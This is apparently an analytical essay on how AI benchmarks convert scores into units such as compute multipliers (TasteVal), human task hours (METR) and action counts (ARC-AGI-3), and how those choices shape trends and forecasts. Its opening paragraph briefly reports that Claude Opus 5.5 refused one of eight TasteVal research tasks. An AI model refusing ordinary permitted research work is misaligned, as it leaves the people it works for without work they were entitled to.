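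Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest multiplier, 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). It is probably more efficient than the best expert attempt, but it refused one of the eight tasks, and the results on the other seven are too uncertain to show whether its advantage is slight or fourfold. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.0), compared with every 14 months before that.

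A multiplier of 2 means reaching the same score in half the time on the same hardware. It does not mean that half as many GPUs would be enough, because a longer run allows more rounds of learning from results, while extra GPUs only allow more experiments in each round.

### When a small gain in score is a large saving

Compute multipliers can be large even when scores barely differ, because extra computation usually has diminishing returns. Suppose each doubling of computation raises an expert's normalized score by the same amount, and the score reaches 1.00 after 40 GPU-hours. The table shows how much computation the expert would need to match an agent's score if each doubling adds 0.05, and if each adds 0.25.

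| Agent's score | GPU-hours needed at 0.05 per doubling | Multiplier | GPU-hours needed at 0.25 per doubling | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 80 | 2.0 | 46 | 1.15 |
| 1.10 | 160 | 4.0 | 53 | 1.3 |
| 1.25 | 1,280 | 32 | 80 | 2.0 |

On the flatter curve, a score 5% above the expert's corresponds to twice the computation, and a score 25% above it corresponds to 32 times the computation. The conversion is also a transform of the score, but the expert's learning curve, not the benchmark's designer, determines its shape.

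Converting scores into compute changes the trend in TasteVal's results. Jaffe and Sherburn also calculate a performance multiplier, a linear min-max score with a weak baseline at 0 and the expert's result at 1. In the same runs, this multiplier has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no acceleration. Before December 2025, each doubling of the multiplier came with about a doubling of compute efficiency. Since then, each has come with about a 29-fold increase (2^(14.6/3.0)), or about 8-fold at the slow end of the confidence interval.

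Flatter learning curves at higher scores could produce this acceleration in compute efficiency even if models' results kept improving at the same pace. The acceleration still matters to a company short of GPUs, because good judgment replaces a lot of computation where the curve is flat. But it isn't evidence that the results are improving faster.

The difference affects forecasts. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the compute multiplier and its recent trend into the AI Futures Model, a published model of AI development, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this substitution naive because it assumes that the trend continues and that eight tasks with quick feedback represent research at the leading companies.

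Saved compute is also worth money only if someone would otherwise have bought it. On the flatter curve, an agent that scores 1.25 has matched 1,280 GPU-hours of an expert's experiments. A company that would never have bought more than 80 GPU-hours for the task has not saved the cost of the other 1,200.

### Scores that no amount of effort reaches

A learning curve may also level off. Suppose the expert's score after c GPU-hours is 1.1 − 4/c. It reaches 1.00 after 40 hours and 1.05 after 80, as on the flatter curve in the table. But a score of 1.09 takes 400 hours instead of 139, and the expert never reaches 1.10. An agent that scores 1.10 then has an infinite multiplier, just as a perfect result has an infinite log-distance score. An experimenter who has watched the expert for only 40 hours can't tell which curve applies.

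TasteVal avoids infinite multipliers by comparing runs at the weaker run's final score, which both have reached. As a result, a lead beyond the expert's score does not raise the multiplier, however large it is. An agent that reaches the expert's score after 20 hours and then stops improving gets a multiplier of 2.0, while an agent that reaches it after 25 hours and goes on to triple it gets 1.6. Runs that fall short of the expert's first submission all get the same multiplier.

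Jaffe and Sherburn reduce both problems by using three references: GPT-4, Claude Opus 5.0 and the human experts. They compare each model with the reference closest in release date, then multiply by the ratios between references to express the result in human units. If a model needed half as much computation as Opus 5.0, and Opus 5.0 had a multiplier of 0.8 against the experts, the model would score 2 × 0.8, or 1.6. This assumes that a ratio measured at one score also holds at another, which may not be true if learning curves have different shapes.

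METR faces a similar difficulty when no one completes a task, and then relies on an estimate of how long an expert would take. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of 228 tasks had no valid human measurement. METR's analysis suggests that about 80% of the estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The longest recorded lengths are probably too long on average, because some tasks rank among the longest only because their lengths were overestimated. Correcting for these errors might lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but METR can't rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

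### Whose hours, and what budget?

How long a task takes depends on who does it. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that METR's human times come from a small, biased sample of people doing contrived tasks. METR's contractors have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities, but they lack the background knowledge of someone already on the project. METR therefore suggests reading a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours.

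Task lengths also depend on how failed attempts are treated. If three people finish a task in 1, 2 and 4 hours and a fourth gives up after 8, METR's method still gives a length of 2 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

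The doubling time is much more stable, changing by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. If all the human times are too short by the same factor, every horizon is too short by that factor, so the ratios between horizons, and therefore the doubling time, stay the same. But an error that grows with the length of the task would change the trend. For example, if stronger professionals worked on the harder tasks, an average professional might need t^1.2 hours where METR recorded t. A doubling time of 3.6 months would actually be 3.0 months (3.6/1.2). ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias with the public data. Even with accurate times, a good fit to past horizons doesn't make a forecast reliable. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* finds that four trend models fit the data equally well but make very different predictions.

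TasteVal's figure depends on its experts in the same way. The best of two or more expert attempts is a demanding standard, and Opus 5.5 would have had a higher multiplier if compared with a typical attempt. Jaffe and Sherburn say a different budget or coding agent could also change the multipliers and their doubling time.

The conclusion also depends on which resource the scores are converted into. Opus 5.5's runs cost on average about one thirtieth as much as the experts' runs. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, using about 17 GPU-hours (40/2.3) instead of 40 saves about $68, probably less than a day of an expert's pay. An employer would therefore care more about the cheaper researcher than about the more efficient experiments, while a laboratory with plenty of money but few GPUs might care more about the experiments.

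These units are still useful because readers can ask whether METR's contractors resemble the people an agent would replace, or whether 40 GPU-hours is a realistic budget. Researchers can also repeat the measurement with other people and budgets. It is much harder to judge whether the worst run in a panel was a realistic zero point for a score.

### Hours of work are not units of ability

Hours have a true zero and a shared unit, but measuring ability in hours doesn't give ability either one. The newsletter Understanding AI compares GPT-2, which could complete tasks that take people about two seconds, with GPT-5, which could complete tasks that take them around three hours. It suggests that GPT-5 could complete tasks "5,400 times 'harder'". The ratio of times is correct, but a task that takes 5,400 times as long is not necessarily 5,400 times as difficult.

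Nguyen and Fithian tested how human time relates to difficulty for AI, using METR's results for 26 models. METR's curve assumes that every doubling of task length makes a task harder by the same amount. They let the data determine the relationship instead, by replacing the logarithm of task length with a flexible increasing function f:

log-odds of success = ability − β × f(log t)

The fitted f is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so 30-minute tasks were barely harder for AI than 2-minute ones. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore took much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The flexible version also predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's straight line.

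Their results also partly support METR's chart. When they plotted the models' fitted abilities and rescaled them to match the chart, the two plots were almost identical. METR's published horizons may therefore track ability better than they track human time. But this agreement depends on their model's ability scale, which, like the Epoch Capabilities Index, rests on an assumed curve. Difficulty also may not keep rising in a straight line on tasks that take weeks or months, where f could flatten again or become steeper.

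The time horizon is better suited to a more practical question, which is how long a job can be before an agent is more likely to fail than succeed. A manager can answer this without a scale of ability, as long as the tasks and people used to measure the horizon are like those in the manager's own company.

### Rescaling the unit again

A benchmark can start with a natural unit and still end with an arbitrary scale. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) tests whether an agent can work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar game without instructions. Its natural unit is the number of actions the agent takes to finish a level. The foundation had ten members of the public try each game. For each level, it ranks those who finished by their number of actions and uses the middle person's count as the baseline (the third best of four or five, for example).

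If h is the human count and a is the agent's, the agent's efficiency is h/a. The benchmark then squares it:

level score = min(1.15, h/a)²

An agent that needs 100 actions where the human needs 10 has an efficiency of 10% but scores 1%. One that needs twice as many actions as the human scores 25%. The cap of 1.15 prevents an agent that finds a shortcut on one level from dominating the average. (The foundation describes the highest level score as 115%, but squaring 1.15 gives 132%.)

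The foundation squares efficiency because it considers 50% too much credit for an agent that takes twice as many actions as the human, and because squaring separates nearly human performance from clearly worse results. These are reasonable aims for a grading rule, but the score no longer directly measures how much work the agent needed, since halving the number of actions quadruples the score.

Squaring can also change how agents rank. Suppose agent A matches the human on one level and needs four times as many actions on another, while agent B needs one and a half times as many on both. If both levels have equal weight, B has the higher average efficiency (0.67 to 0.63), but squaring each level's efficiency before averaging puts A ahead (0.53 to 0.44).

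Taking the square root undoes the squaring for a single level's score, but not for an average. When the benchmark launched, Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%. The first of a game's five levels has a weight of 1/15, so an agent could get that score by completing only the first level of every game, using about 3.7 times as many actions as the human. Another agent could get it by matching the human on the first level in 7.5% of the games and completing nothing else. Without squaring, the first agent would score 1.8% and the second would still score 0.5%.

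The paper's example of an agent that takes ten times as many actions as the human can't occur on the official leaderboard, because the foundation stops an agent after five times the median human count. The foundation says this cutoff has a negligible effect because squaring efficiency leaves such slow solutions with so little credit. Without squaring, the same solutions would earn up to about 20% on a level, so the choice of scale also determined which attempts the foundation thought were worth paying to finish.
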